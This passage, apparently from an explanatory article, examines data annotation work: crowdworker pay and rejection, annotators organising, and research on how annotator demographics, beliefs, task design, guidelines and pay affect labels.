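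Most clients had only a vague idea of who did their work, and many imagined "the general public". They then narrowed this group down in different ways, some just by gut feeling. One client wanted workers with an approval rate above 95% on past work, while others required 98% or 99%. The minimum number of completed tasks was 50 for one client, 100 for another and 1,000 for a third. One posted tasks during British, Australian and American working hours to reach people there, and one recorded keystrokes to catch automated answers.

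Eleven clients set their pay by multiplying a minimum wage by the time they thought the task would take, and another eleven picked a sum that felt right, such as 50 cents. The time estimates were rough, so even well-meaning clients could set the wrong pay. Twelve clients guessed the time themselves and nine asked colleagues to try the task, but only three ran a formal pilot with people from the platform. Kummerfeld aimed to pay $12 an hour for two tasks of his own. According to reviews by the people who did them, the harder task actually paid between $7.88 and $14.59 an hour, and the easier one between $22.15 and $50.53.

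Rothschild and colleagues noticed that clients talked about "good data" but "bad actors". Nobody asked who had made satisfactory labels, but clients blamed unsatisfactory ones on cheats. Some academics were annoyed that people did their tasks for the money, which seems unreasonable given that the work was paid. Their worry about fraud had a basis, however, since some people click at random and software can fill in forms.

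### Annotators organise

On Mechanical Turk, clients could see how often other clients had approved a worker's work, but Amazon gave workers no way to look up a client's record. In *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, workers repeatedly complained that a client could refuse to pay for work and still keep it. The magazine dates an early response, a program called Turkopticon, to February 2009.

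Turkopticon adds reviews of clients to the Mechanical Turk page, so that workers can see how a client has treated others before they accept a task. Irani and Silberman describe it in *Turkopticon* as an activist project, and argue that systems like Mechanical Turk rely on keeping workers invisible. Gray and Suri's book *Ghost Work* (2019) later gave this hidden labour its best-known name.

By September 2013, 21,160 people had registered with Turkopticon, according to its makers. The makers had hoped to embarrass Amazon into building its own rating system for employers. Instead, they report, Amazon's executives said the community was handling such problems. In *From critical design to critical infrastructure*, the makers write that they never meant the program to solve the problems of crowdsourcing, because the economic forces behind it were too large.

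The project later moved from software towards organising. In *Turkopticon*, a history covering 2009 to 2024, Irani introduces Sherry Stanley, who lived on a farm in West Virginia and was the first Mechanical Turk worker to become the project's lead organiser. Amazon has since closed Mechanical Turk, so some of the issues its workers fought over no longer exist, but annotators elsewhere have organised too. The Venezuelans warned each other on Facebook and WhatsApp about faulty tasks that would mark correct answers as mistakes. Annotators in Buenos Aires, who had an employer to negotiate with, won a fixed salary and benefits, and by 2019 were asking for home working and better health cover.

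### The case for the work and for strict instructions

Many annotators value these jobs. Most in Sofia were satisfied with their pay and flexible hours, though many wanted steadier work. In Buenos Aires, several were the first in their families to have a desk job after generations of informal cleaning or building work. One, who had risen from annotator to quality analyst, told the researchers, "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated." A Venezuelan named Juan could have earned about as much harvesting crops in Colombia, but labelling let him stay with his family.

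Explaining all this away as symbolic power would be patronising, because these workers knew their alternatives better than any visiting researcher. Closing the firms or platforms would have left many of them worse off. A defender of the industry can also argue that comparing a Venezuelan's earnings with an American minimum wage is misleading when the local minimum is a dollar a month.

But a job can be someone's best option and still be unfair. The low Venezuelan minimum wage doesn't justify keeping money a person earned before a ban, or running a week of unpaid training, as one of the platforms did. Firms can also select for dependence when they hire. A project manager in Buenos Aires said that if a candidate seemed able to find work elsewhere, the firm preferred to hire someone else. That policy is generous if the aim is to help those with the fewest chances, but it also gives the firm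 employees who can't easily leave.

Firms and clients also have reasonable arguments for strict instructions. The founder in Sofia said that inconsistent labels usually came from different interpretations rather than laziness. One platform told its annotators to think like a machine, explaining that if someone labels a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car may learn the mistake and cause an accident. Annotators also often preferred clear instructions and short lists of categories, especially under tight deadlines. The team at the petrol station had wide freedom in choosing categories and found it stressful.

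The Argentine firm's largest client wrote the instructions together with the firm's managers and team leaders, and spent time and money on training. Annotators still had little say, but the managers and team leaders, who were closer to the work than the client, had some.

These arguments are strongest where the client knows something that annotators don't, such as which kinds of vehicle a driving system must recognise. They are weaker for the photographs of faces, because the client could decide which ethnic labels its product would use, but paying for the labels didn't make them accurate.

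### How a rejection could change a label

Rejection is the most plausible way for working conditions to alter data. Some of the clients Rothschild and colleagues interviewed treated the most common answer as correct and rejected submissions that didn't match it. These clients used the majority vote to decide which workers to pay as well as which label to keep.

In the earlier example, two annotators thought sarcastic remarks about politicians were ordinary political speech, and so disagreed with the majority on 20 of 100 comments. Suppose that each comment is a separate task, and that one of them has had all 400 of her earlier tasks approved. If the client rejects her 20 minority answers, she loses the pay for them, and her approval rate falls to 480 out of 500, or 96%. She no longer qualifies to work for clients who require 98% or 99%. To get back to 99%, she needs 1,500 more approved tasks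 with no rejections.

The next time she sees sarcasm about a politician, she has good reason to mark it offensive. If she does, even disaggregated data will show agreement that didn't exist, and no statistical method can recover an opinion she never recorded. If she doesn't, the approval threshold may exclude her from later projects, which would leave a group of annotators who agree more often.

None of these studies measured how often either happens. Rejections were rare in the Mechanical Turk logs, at 0.6% of tasks, but the researchers knew the outcome of fewer than a third of the tasks. A low rate could also mean either that clients seldom punished disagreement or that workers had learned to avoid disagreeing. Hara and colleagues suggest that some workers may have given up on tasks rather than risk a rejection.

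Gonzalo's account of the hate speech task is the clearest sign that an annotator's recorded label can differ from his own view, but it has two possible explanations. He may have understood the client's definition and applied it, as a conscientious annotator would under the prescriptive approach, or he may have given way because he couldn't afford to lose income to a ban. Better pay and a secure contract would make no difference in the first case, but might change his label in the second. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to give similar annotators the same posts and definition, and vary only what happens to those who disagree.

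## How much of the difference between labels comes from who the annotators are

Gonzalo thought that a Latino would read "kick the latinos out" differently from his client. If background often affects how people read a sentence, changing who labels a dataset should change the labels. Researchers have tried to measure how much, and their results seem to conflict. Some report strong links between annotators' beliefs and their labels, while others find that age, gender and ethnicity account for very little of the difference between labels. Part of the conflict comes from comparing numbers that measure different things.

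### Dividing up the variation

Suppose many annotators rate many comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Statisticians measure how widely the ratings spread with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean. They can then divide the variance among its sources:

- Items: some comments are worse than others, and nearly everyone rates them higher.
- Annotators: some people give higher ratings than others, whatever the comment.
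- Particular reactions: someone may be lenient in general but hate jokes about councils.
- The remainder: slips, moods and changes of mind. Researchers can only separate these from particular reactions if each annotator rates the same or similar things several times.

This list already includes differences between demographic groups. If older people give higher ratings in general, that is part of the variation between annotators, but if they only object more to swear words, that is part of annotators' reactions to particular items. Individual annotators can also differ a great deal even when demographic groups do not.

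In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models summarised sentences in emojis. For 290 sentences in Bangla, three people each rated how well all eight summaries captured the sentence's emotion, which gave 6,960 ratings.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Annotator | 29.1% |
| Annotator's reaction to a particular sentence | 22.9% |
| Sentence | 7.3% |
| Remainder | 32.6% |

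The other 8% or so involves differences between the language models. The annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for every extra emoji, and another gave no more. When the researchers left out one annotator at a time, the top-ranked model changed in two of the three cases, and one model went from first place to last.

But all three annotators were university-educated Bangla speakers of about the same age, so the 29.1% describes differences between individuals. A client who recorded their language, age group and education would have learned almost nothing about who was strict. The percentages are also rough because they come from only three people, and another three could have produced quite different ones.

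### How a small share can change labels

Group differences can be small in this kind of table and still matter. In an invented example, two equally large groups rate the same comments, and the stricter group's average is 0.2 points higher on every comment. Each group is 0.1 points from the overall average, so group membership contributes a variance of 0.1² = 0.01. If the total variance is 1.4, group membership explains

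0.01 / 1.4 = 0.7%

Suppose the comments contribute 0.49. That leaves 0.90 for differences between people in the same group who rate the same comment. If one person from each group rates a comment, and ratings follow a bell curve, the person from the stricter group will give the higher rating only about 56% of the time. Using their groups to guess which of the two is stricter is therefore little better than flipping a coin. This is why the ecological fallacy, mentioned earlier, leads to poor guesses about individual annotators.

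But a website can use the average of many annotators' ratings. Suppose it removes every comment with an average rating of 3 or more, and it replaces a large team from the gentler group with an equally large team from the stricter one. Every average rises by 0.2, so a comment that used to score 2.9 now scores 3.1 and is removed. If the comments' averages centre on 3, the change will push about 11% of comments over the cut-off, or about 4% if the cut-off is 4.

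The share of variance explained also depends on how large the groups are. If only 5% of the annotators belonged to the stricter group, the same difference of 0.2 would explain about 0.14% of the variance. A minority can hold a distinct view and hardly affect the total variance because it supplies few of the ratings.

### Beliefs about racism

Annotators' beliefs are among the characteristics most strongly linked to how they label. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that insulted nobody. Participants also answered questions about their attitudes, including a scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

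The higher people scored on this scale, the less racist they found the prejudiced posts, with a correlation of −0.57. Squaring the correlation shows that the scale accounts for about a third of the variance in people's average ratings over five posts. Its share for single ratings would be a good deal smaller, because averaging removes the differences between posts and much of the random variation.

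Race made less difference than beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Beliefs mattered much less for the posts in African American English than for the prejudiced ones. The correlation between the racism scale and ratings of how racist the African American English posts were was 0.09, so the scale accounted for less than 1% of the variance in those ratings.

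In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, six per post. Those who scored higher on racist beliefs again rated prejudiced posts as less offensive and less racist, with regression coefficients of −0.13 and −0.19. The link looks weaker than in the first study, although a regression coefficient isn't directly comparable with a correlation. The researchers had also cut each attitude scale to a single question, which measures a belief less precisely.

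Someone who thinks racism is no longer a serious problem will probably see less of it in a post, so it isn't surprising that beliefs predict these labels so well. Because the scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion, the correlation explains less than its strength suggests, though it is still useful to a client who wants to know whose view of racism a dataset contains.

### Age and race in an American sample

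Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited annotators whose sex, age and race matched the US population. In one part of the study, 262 people each rated the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black participants gave higher ratings than other groups, about 0.29 points above white participants for the same comment. People in their early sixties gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings didn't differ significantly.

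These results depend on the researchers' statistical model, which allowed for some comments being worse than others but not for some annotators being stricter than others. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, refitted the model with an adjustment for each annotator's general strictness. The table gives the difference in points, with the standard error in brackets. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next, and a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant.

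| Comparison | Adjusted for comments only | Adjusted for comments and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian participants | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic and Asian participants | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| White and Asian participants | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Women and men | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.01 (0.07) |

The estimated differences between groups hardly changed, but their uncertainty grew enough that none remained statistically significant. The original model had counted 50 ratings from one strict person as 50 separate pieces of evidence about her race and age, although they mostly reflect how she rates as an individual.

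With the larger standard error, the difference between Black and Asian participants could plausibly be anything from −0.13 to 0.50. That range includes both no difference and one large enough to change many labels, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the groups agree. A representative sample of 262 Americans contains only about 35 Black people. Narrowing the range would require recruiting more people, because having the same people rate more comments would help very little.

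The standard errors grew about 3.6 times, which also gives a rough idea of how much individuals differ. A standard formula for repeated ratings from the same people puts the growth at √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of variation that comes from general strictness. With m = 50, ρ is about 0.24, so by this estimate nearly a quarter of the variation in how people rated the same comment came from some annotators being stricter than others.

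Pei and Jurgens also reported group differences in other tasks. Participants with a college degree rated emails about 0.15 points less polite than those with only a high school diploma did. The researchers used the same kind of model there, so the same caution applies.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with the comments' original scores. White participants' averages correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian participants' at about 0.4. They suggest that the original annotators were probably white. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings on average, most of them presumably from white participants. An average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it will correlate better with almost any sensible set of scores, whoever produced them.

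### Differences between countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 40 English comments each, and collected at least three ratings of every comment from each of eight world regions. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and respect for authority.

Annotators in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from annotators elsewhere. Davani and colleagues link the regional differences to individuals' moral values, and they warn against assuming that everyone in a region is alike.

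The choice of comments probably made these differences easier to find. Half were ones on which earlier annotators had tended to disagree, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. That selection is sensible for studying disagreement, but the study's figures don't apply to an ordinary comment section, where most posts are harmless and most people recognize them as harmless. There, the comments themselves would account for a different share of the variance, even with the same annotators.

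Participants also had to report that they read and wrote English well, so the Egyptians in the study may be unlike most Egyptians. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Perhaps some people reading in a second language guessed instead of saying they were unsure. If so, some of the regional variation comes from misreadings, which remained in the data after the researchers removed the "I do not understand" answers.

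### Faces and street scenes

Annotators' backgrounds can also be linked to how they label pictures. Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, recruited 98 people, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, and asked them to estimate people's incomes from portraits. Estimates differed significantly with the annotator's ethnicity, but more clearly with the ethnicity of the person in the portrait.

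The researchers report an effect size of 0.14 for the annotator's ethnicity and 0.27 for the portrait's. These are partial effect sizes, which compare each effect with only the unexplained variation relevant to it, so they don't mean that 14% and 27% of all the variation came from these sources. With seven groups of 14 annotators, chance alone would produce an average effect size of about 0.07. The effect of annotators' ethnicity may well be real, but it is probably smaller than 0.14.

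When estimating income, annotators of different ethnicities did not differ significantly in how they judged the portrait groups. They seem to have largely shared the same stereotypes. If everyone guesses that people of one ethnicity earn less, that pattern counts as a difference between items when the variance is divided up, even though a photograph doesn't show income. A large share of variance for items therefore doesn't prove that the labels are free of prejudice, and a more diverse team wouldn't remove a prejudice that all its members hold.

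In a second experiment, 210 people on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street scenes. Accuracy again differed significantly with ethnicity, even though this task has fairly clear right answers. Haliburton and colleagues say the source of the difference is unclear and warn readers not to conclude that some ethnic groups are better annotators. Their analysis included only ethnicity and sex, so the difference could come from other factors that vary with ethnicity on the platform, such as country, equipment or practice at the task.

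### Whether a person's group improves prediction

If group membership explained much about how individuals label, adding it to a model that predicts each annotator's labels should improve the predictions. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 111,780 labels from 5,002 people who had judged whether comments were toxic.

They started with the system by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, which gives each annotator a separate final layer, and added a layer for each group, so that all women shared one, for example, or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they built versions with people shuffled among the groups at random. The extra layers alone could improve both versions, so only an advantage for the unshuffled version would show that the groups carried real information.

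The researchers found no significant gains from adding group layers, with either real or random groups, for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women's labels, the average F1 score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones.

The experiment tested only whether demographic information helps a model that has already learned from about 17 labels by each person (each gave roughly 22, and the researchers held back a quarter for testing). If a woman tends to mark sexist jokes as toxic, a model can learn this more directly from her own labels than from her gender. Orlikowski and colleagues say their results don't show that demographic information is useless, since a group's average can still serve as a starting guess about an individual.

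That may explain why adding groups did improve the jury software's predictions when the model had no information about individuals. A group average is most useful for predicting the labels of someone who hasn't labelled anything yet.

### A study that credits the tweets with 92%

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses labels on 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had marked as sexist or not. It attributes about 92% of the variance in the labels to the tweets and 8% to demographic factors.

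Their published variances don't support that division. For yes-or-no labels, this kind of model assumes a fixed remainder of about 3.29, which gives the following shares:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual annotators | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Remainder | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The first three rows add up to 92.3%, so the figure credited to the tweets includes the annotators' share. The remaining 8% doesn't measure demographic factors, which the model estimates separately as average shifts and which aren't in this table. The tweets are still by far the largest source, but the study hasn't shown that demographic factors explain 8%, or any other share.

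It also found that annotators in Africa had about 0.06 times the odds of marking a tweet as sexist, compared with similar annotators in Europe. If a European annotator had a 50% chance of marking a tweet as sexist, a comparable annotator in Africa would have about a 6% chance.

The difference between annotators can be this large even when the tweet is the main influence on the label, because most tweets in this model are far from borderline. If a tweet is one standard deviation more sexist than the borderline one, the European annotator would mark it as sexist about 99.7% of the time and the African annotator about 95% of the time. The gap shrinks to about five percentage points, although the odds ratio is the same.

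The estimate for Africa is also misleading by itself. In the model, Black annotators have about 5.5 times the odds of white annotators, which partly offsets the effect for Africa. A Black annotator in Africa would have about a third of the odds of a white European.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) gives better figures for the share that groups explain, because it looks only at how ratings of the same item vary. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of this variation in the D3CODE data, 2.6% in Pei and Jurgens's data, or 1.7% in DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

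These shares are small, but by the same measure the invented groups explain only 1.1% (0.01/0.91). If two groups of equal size explained 6.2% of that variation, their averages would differ by nearly half a point on every comment.

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* cites Deng and others' analysis of eight datasets, in which traits such as age, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic traits are a less consistent guide in tasks with less social content, such as judging how similar two words are.

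### Differences that depend on the wording

All these figures could miss a group that reacts differently to only a few comments. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one rates a tenth of the comments one point higher than the other does and rates the rest the same. Its average is only 0.1 points higher, and that difference would explain less than 0.2% of a total variance of 1.4. Yet if those comments insult the group, they may be the ones a moderator most needs to get right.

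Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns in four datasets of offensive or hateful comments. They measured hundreds of features of the wording, such as the number of hateful words, and tested whether annotators' traits affected the labels on their own or only in combination with something else. Their method shrinks estimates of weak or uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect that it drops may still exist.

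In Pei and Jurgens's Reddit comments and in a collection called Measuring Hate Speech, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. Among the Reddit comments, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, so the two patterns largely cancel in an analysis of age alone.

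But one of the combinations was probably due to chance. Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to slang, misspellings and other unusual words. When the researchers read the comments, they found that Hindu annotators had happened to receive more comments of this kind that they considered harmless. With hundreds of possible combinations, some will look meaningful because of which comments each annotator happened to label.

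Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE annotators into two halves and analysed each half separately. In both halves, people who cared more about protecting others from harm rated comments differently from those who cared less. No other trait had an effect by itself in both. Only about half of all the effects appeared in both halves, even though the comments were the same and the two groups had similar backgrounds.

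The last dataset, which Orlikowski and colleagues had also used, was too large to analyse whole, so Maurer and colleagues took three samples. Only two annotator characteristics mattered by themselves in all three: whether the person was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought the website should remove it. Both are opinions about the comment the person had just rated, so it is unsurprising that they predict the rating. Questions predict a label better the closer they come to asking for it again, which was also the problem, to a lesser degree, with the racism scale.

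### What clients can use these numbers for

The share of variance is the relevant number for a client who wants to predict one person's next label, and it suggests that collecting more of that person's labels helps more than asking about their age or ethnicity. Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. Neither result helps much with deciding whom to hire for a large team, because most of the individual variation cancels out in the team's average.

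*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* explains that if annotators' individual deviations are unrelated, averaging over n people divides that part of the variance by n, while a difference between groups stays the same size. In the invented example, with three people from each group, chance would typically separate the two averages for a comment by almost 0.8 points, hiding the real difference of 0.2. With 180 people from each group, the typical gap from chance would be 0.1.

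A client who uses a handful of annotators for a whole dataset gets much less of this benefit. If the same three people label every comment, one person's strictness affects the entire dataset, however many comments the client adds. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that they would need 27 annotators to rank their eight language models reliably, and that no number of extra sentences would make up for having only three.

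A significance test checks whether a study had enough evidence to tell a difference from chance, not how large the difference is. A tiny difference can be statistically significant if the study includes enough people, and one large enough to change many labels can fail the test, as the reanalysis of Pei and Jurgens's data shows. A client deciding whom to hire needs the estimated difference and its range of uncertainty, preferably for the kinds of comment the model will judge.

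Even a well-measured difference between one group of annotators and the rest affects a comment's label only if someone from that group rates the comment. If 13% of annotators belong to the group and a client picks three at random for each comment, about 66% of comments will have no annotator from that group.

These numbers can't show why groups differ. Annotators in Africa may have had different ideas about sexism, but they may also have been less familiar with the slang, or more worried about a client rejecting their work. Researchers can't assign people a nationality at random, so separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies the instructions or the pay within each country.

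## Whether instructions, task design and pay change the labels

Researchers can randomly assign annotators a screen layout, a set of guidelines or a rate of pay, which they can't do with nationality. The groups then differ only by chance in who the annotators are. If every group also labels the same items, any large difference between their labels must come from the layout, guidelines or pay they were assigned.

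### Five screens for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and asked them which tweets contained hate speech and which contained offensive language. A tweet could contain both. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and labelled up to 50 tweets for a fixed hourly wage. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. In every version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

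| Version | Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

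Annotators using version D applied the hate speech label a quarter more often than those using version A. Kern and colleagues suspect that most clients use something like version A, because it needs the fewest clicks. Version A also produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on when they could have ticked two, or seeing the categories side by side may have made them think more about the difference. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

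The order of the questions also mattered. B and C differ only in order, and so do D and E, which gives four comparisons. In three of them, a question got fewer yeses when it came second. The largest drop, from 59.0% to 54.4%, was for offensive language when annotators had already gone through all their tweets once. Kern and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired or bored by then.

In an earlier experiment by Beck and others, which Kern and colleagues also summarise, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. They marked 40.0% as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and about 34% or 35% when the questions were split. The later experiment found the opposite effect of splitting the questions, so a client can't correct for screen layout by adding a few points to every count.

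These effects are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary stream of tweets, because Kern and colleagues deliberately included many difficult ones. Earlier annotators had disagreed about 64% of them.

To see whether the differences affected a trained model, the researchers trained BERT, a language model, separately on each version's labels for 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Their main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the model's accuracy on tweets labelled as offensive (or hateful) and its accuracy on the rest. On test labels from all five versions combined, scores for offensive language ranged from 77.2% for the model trained on version A to 80.2% for version C, and scores for hate speech ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

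The models also made different predictions. For offensive language, the models trained on versions B to E agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.86 and 0.90. The version A model agreed less with them, at 0.68 to 0.75. However, no model did better on test labels from its own version than on labels from the others. A model that had learned the habits its version's screen encouraged would be expected to do better on its own version's labels.

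The majority labels differed more between versions than the predictions did. For hate speech, alpha between the versions was only 0.48 to 0.60. Some of that disagreement came from using different annotators for each version, with only three per tweet. Nobody ran the same version twice with new annotators, so it's unclear how much. The shares in the table are better evidence, since they average over about 9,000 labels each and the significance tests allowed for differences between annotators. They show that screen design can move the labels on contested tweets by several percentage points, and that it affects model scores less.

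Effort may be part of the reason. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis that includes the earlier experiment, Beck (2025) also tested how annotators handled pre-filled labels that he told them an AI had produced. They corrected fewer mistakes when they had to supply the right value as well as flag the error. Annotators will therefore accept more labels when an interface makes it laborious to disagree, whatever they believe.

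Beck also found that annotators whose first language wasn't English marked significantly fewer English tweets as hateful, even though all of them lived in the United States. This difference comes from the annotators rather than the conditions of their work, but clients influence it when they decide where to hire. Beck mentions a dataset of English tweets in which 48% of the people labelling hate speech lived in Venezuela.

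### Rules and examples

Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement among annotators in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The experiment didn't measure whether the annotators were right, because there is no independent set of correct labels for hate speech.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, measured how accurately 307 annotators completed an image task. They borrowed the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule names the facts that decide a case, such as driving faster than 55 miles per hour, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at "excessive speed", leaves the judgement to whoever applies it. They randomly gave annotators rules, incomplete rules or standards, and offered some people in each group a bonus for accuracy.

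Annotators given rules were 14% more accurate than those given standards. They also found the instructions more helpful and reported trouble with fewer images. The group given both rules and a bonus was the most accurate, labeling about 87% of images correctly, but took 3.4 seconds per image, about a third longer than the fastest group.

A result like this depends on where the right answers come from. If the answer key follows the client's rule, people who have read the rule will match it more often, whether or not the rule is a good one. Beck describes an experiment by Sap and others in which annotators marked fewer tweets as toxic when they were asked to consider a tweet's dialect and its author's likely racial background. A client could defend either set of labels, and somebody who saw only the finished dataset wouldn't know which instructions had produced it.

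The examples in guidelines can also influence annotators in ways the client didn't intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Annotators had written the questions after reading about eight examples on average. The researchers identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, then counted how often it appeared in the annotators' questions.

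On average, 73% of the examples given to annotators shared one pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions the annotators wrote. Sometimes annotators used the pattern more often than the examples did. In a dataset called Quoref, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words, as did almost 60% of the finished questions.

Some patterns come from the subject itself, since people asked to write questions about the duration of events will often begin with "how long". To separate this effect from that of the examples in the guidelines, Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets using guidelines without examples. The usual pattern became substantially less common, so the examples had caused at least part of the repetition.

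The researchers then trained models only on questions that fitted the pattern and tested them on both kinds, using seven datasets. The smaller models averaged an F1 score of 55.9 on questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers and has many questions beginning "how many", the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. The larger models' average fell less, from 54.5 to 50.0, but it leaves out DROP, which the researchers tested with only one model. Without DROP, the smaller models' average falls by about 16%, still roughly twice the larger models' 8%.

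The gap was much smaller when the models were trained on all the collected questions, as clients would normally do, at 56.4 against 52.4 for the smaller models and 54.8 against 53.4 for the larger ones. On DROP, the model did slightly better on questions without the pattern, so its earlier failure on them came from what was missing in its training data, not from the questions being harder.

These annotators were writing text, so the experiment applies more directly to the answers that annotators write for chatbots than to labeling. An annotator who has seen eight sample answers that all open with a compliment may well open their own the same way. The experiment doesn't show that examples change the label someone gives to an existing comment.

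Experiments with random assignment therefore give strong evidence that instructions affect how much annotators agree, how accurate they are and what they write. There is also evidence that the examples in instructions affect how models generalise.

### What extra money buys

The evidence on pay is more mixed. In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay got people to do more work but not better work. One task was to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Watts said this was "actually quite difficult" when the traffic moved slowly, according to The Penn Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine. People who were paid more stayed longer, but a bonus for accuracy had no measurable effect on it.

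Mason and Watts's explanation was that people judged the value of their work by the pay, so those who earned more thought their work was worth more and felt no better rewarded than the others. The method of payment did make a difference, as people did better work for less money when they had to complete a set quantity to get paid than when they were paid for each piece.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found cases in which extra pay did improve quality. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article and paid people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents to find them. Some people could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. People offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people offered none. Guaranteeing everyone the extra dollar worked equally well, but cost $1.50 per person instead of about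 $0.97.

A five-cent bonus had little effect, which may explain why some earlier studies with tiny bonuses found no effect. In a separate task, a dollar bonus also made people better at telling whether two pictures were identical. It didn't significantly help them transcribe handwriting or short recordings of speakers with heavy accents.

Ho and colleagues think that whether a bonus improves the work depends on whether extra effort does. Rereading an article will probably turn up more mistakes, and each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. People already transcribed about 95% of the handwritten words correctly, so there was little left to improve. With the recordings they got only about 75% right, but those who spent longer did no better, perhaps because they couldn't make out the words. This might also explain the results for the traffic pictures, since a bonus doesn't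 help people tell apart two pictures that look almost the same.

Ho and colleagues offer another explanation for why their results conflict with those of Mason and Watts. Their workers didn't know how much they had to do to get paid at all, so they worked harder to be safe when more money was at stake. To test for this caution, Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

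This is the clearest experimental evidence here that the possibility of rejection changes how annotators work. That possibility improved proofreading because the text contained actual errors to find. In a subjective task such as labelling sarcasm, the same pressure can only make annotators try harder to guess what the client will accept.

Effort can affect judgements of harm. A careful annotator may look up a slang word or notice a veiled threat that a hurried one would miss. But if two annotators both understand a comment and still disagree about whether it is offensive, paying them more won't give them new facts that would settle the question.

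Bonuses have a further problem when the labels are of offensiveness, because the client needs something to measure. Ho and colleagues compared each worker's finds with those of other workers, which is reasonable for spelling errors. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* reports an experiment on Mechanical Turk in which people were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. If the labels were of offensiveness, such a bonus would reward workers for hiding views that differ from the majority's, much as rejections can.

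Laux and colleagues directly compared pay with instructions. A £3 bonus on top of a basic payment of £4.50 raised accuracy by 3%, much less than clear rules did. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested a motive other than money. They asked about 2,500 people to label the same medical images, and told some of them that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. Beck reports that annotators were more active when the task seemed meaningful.

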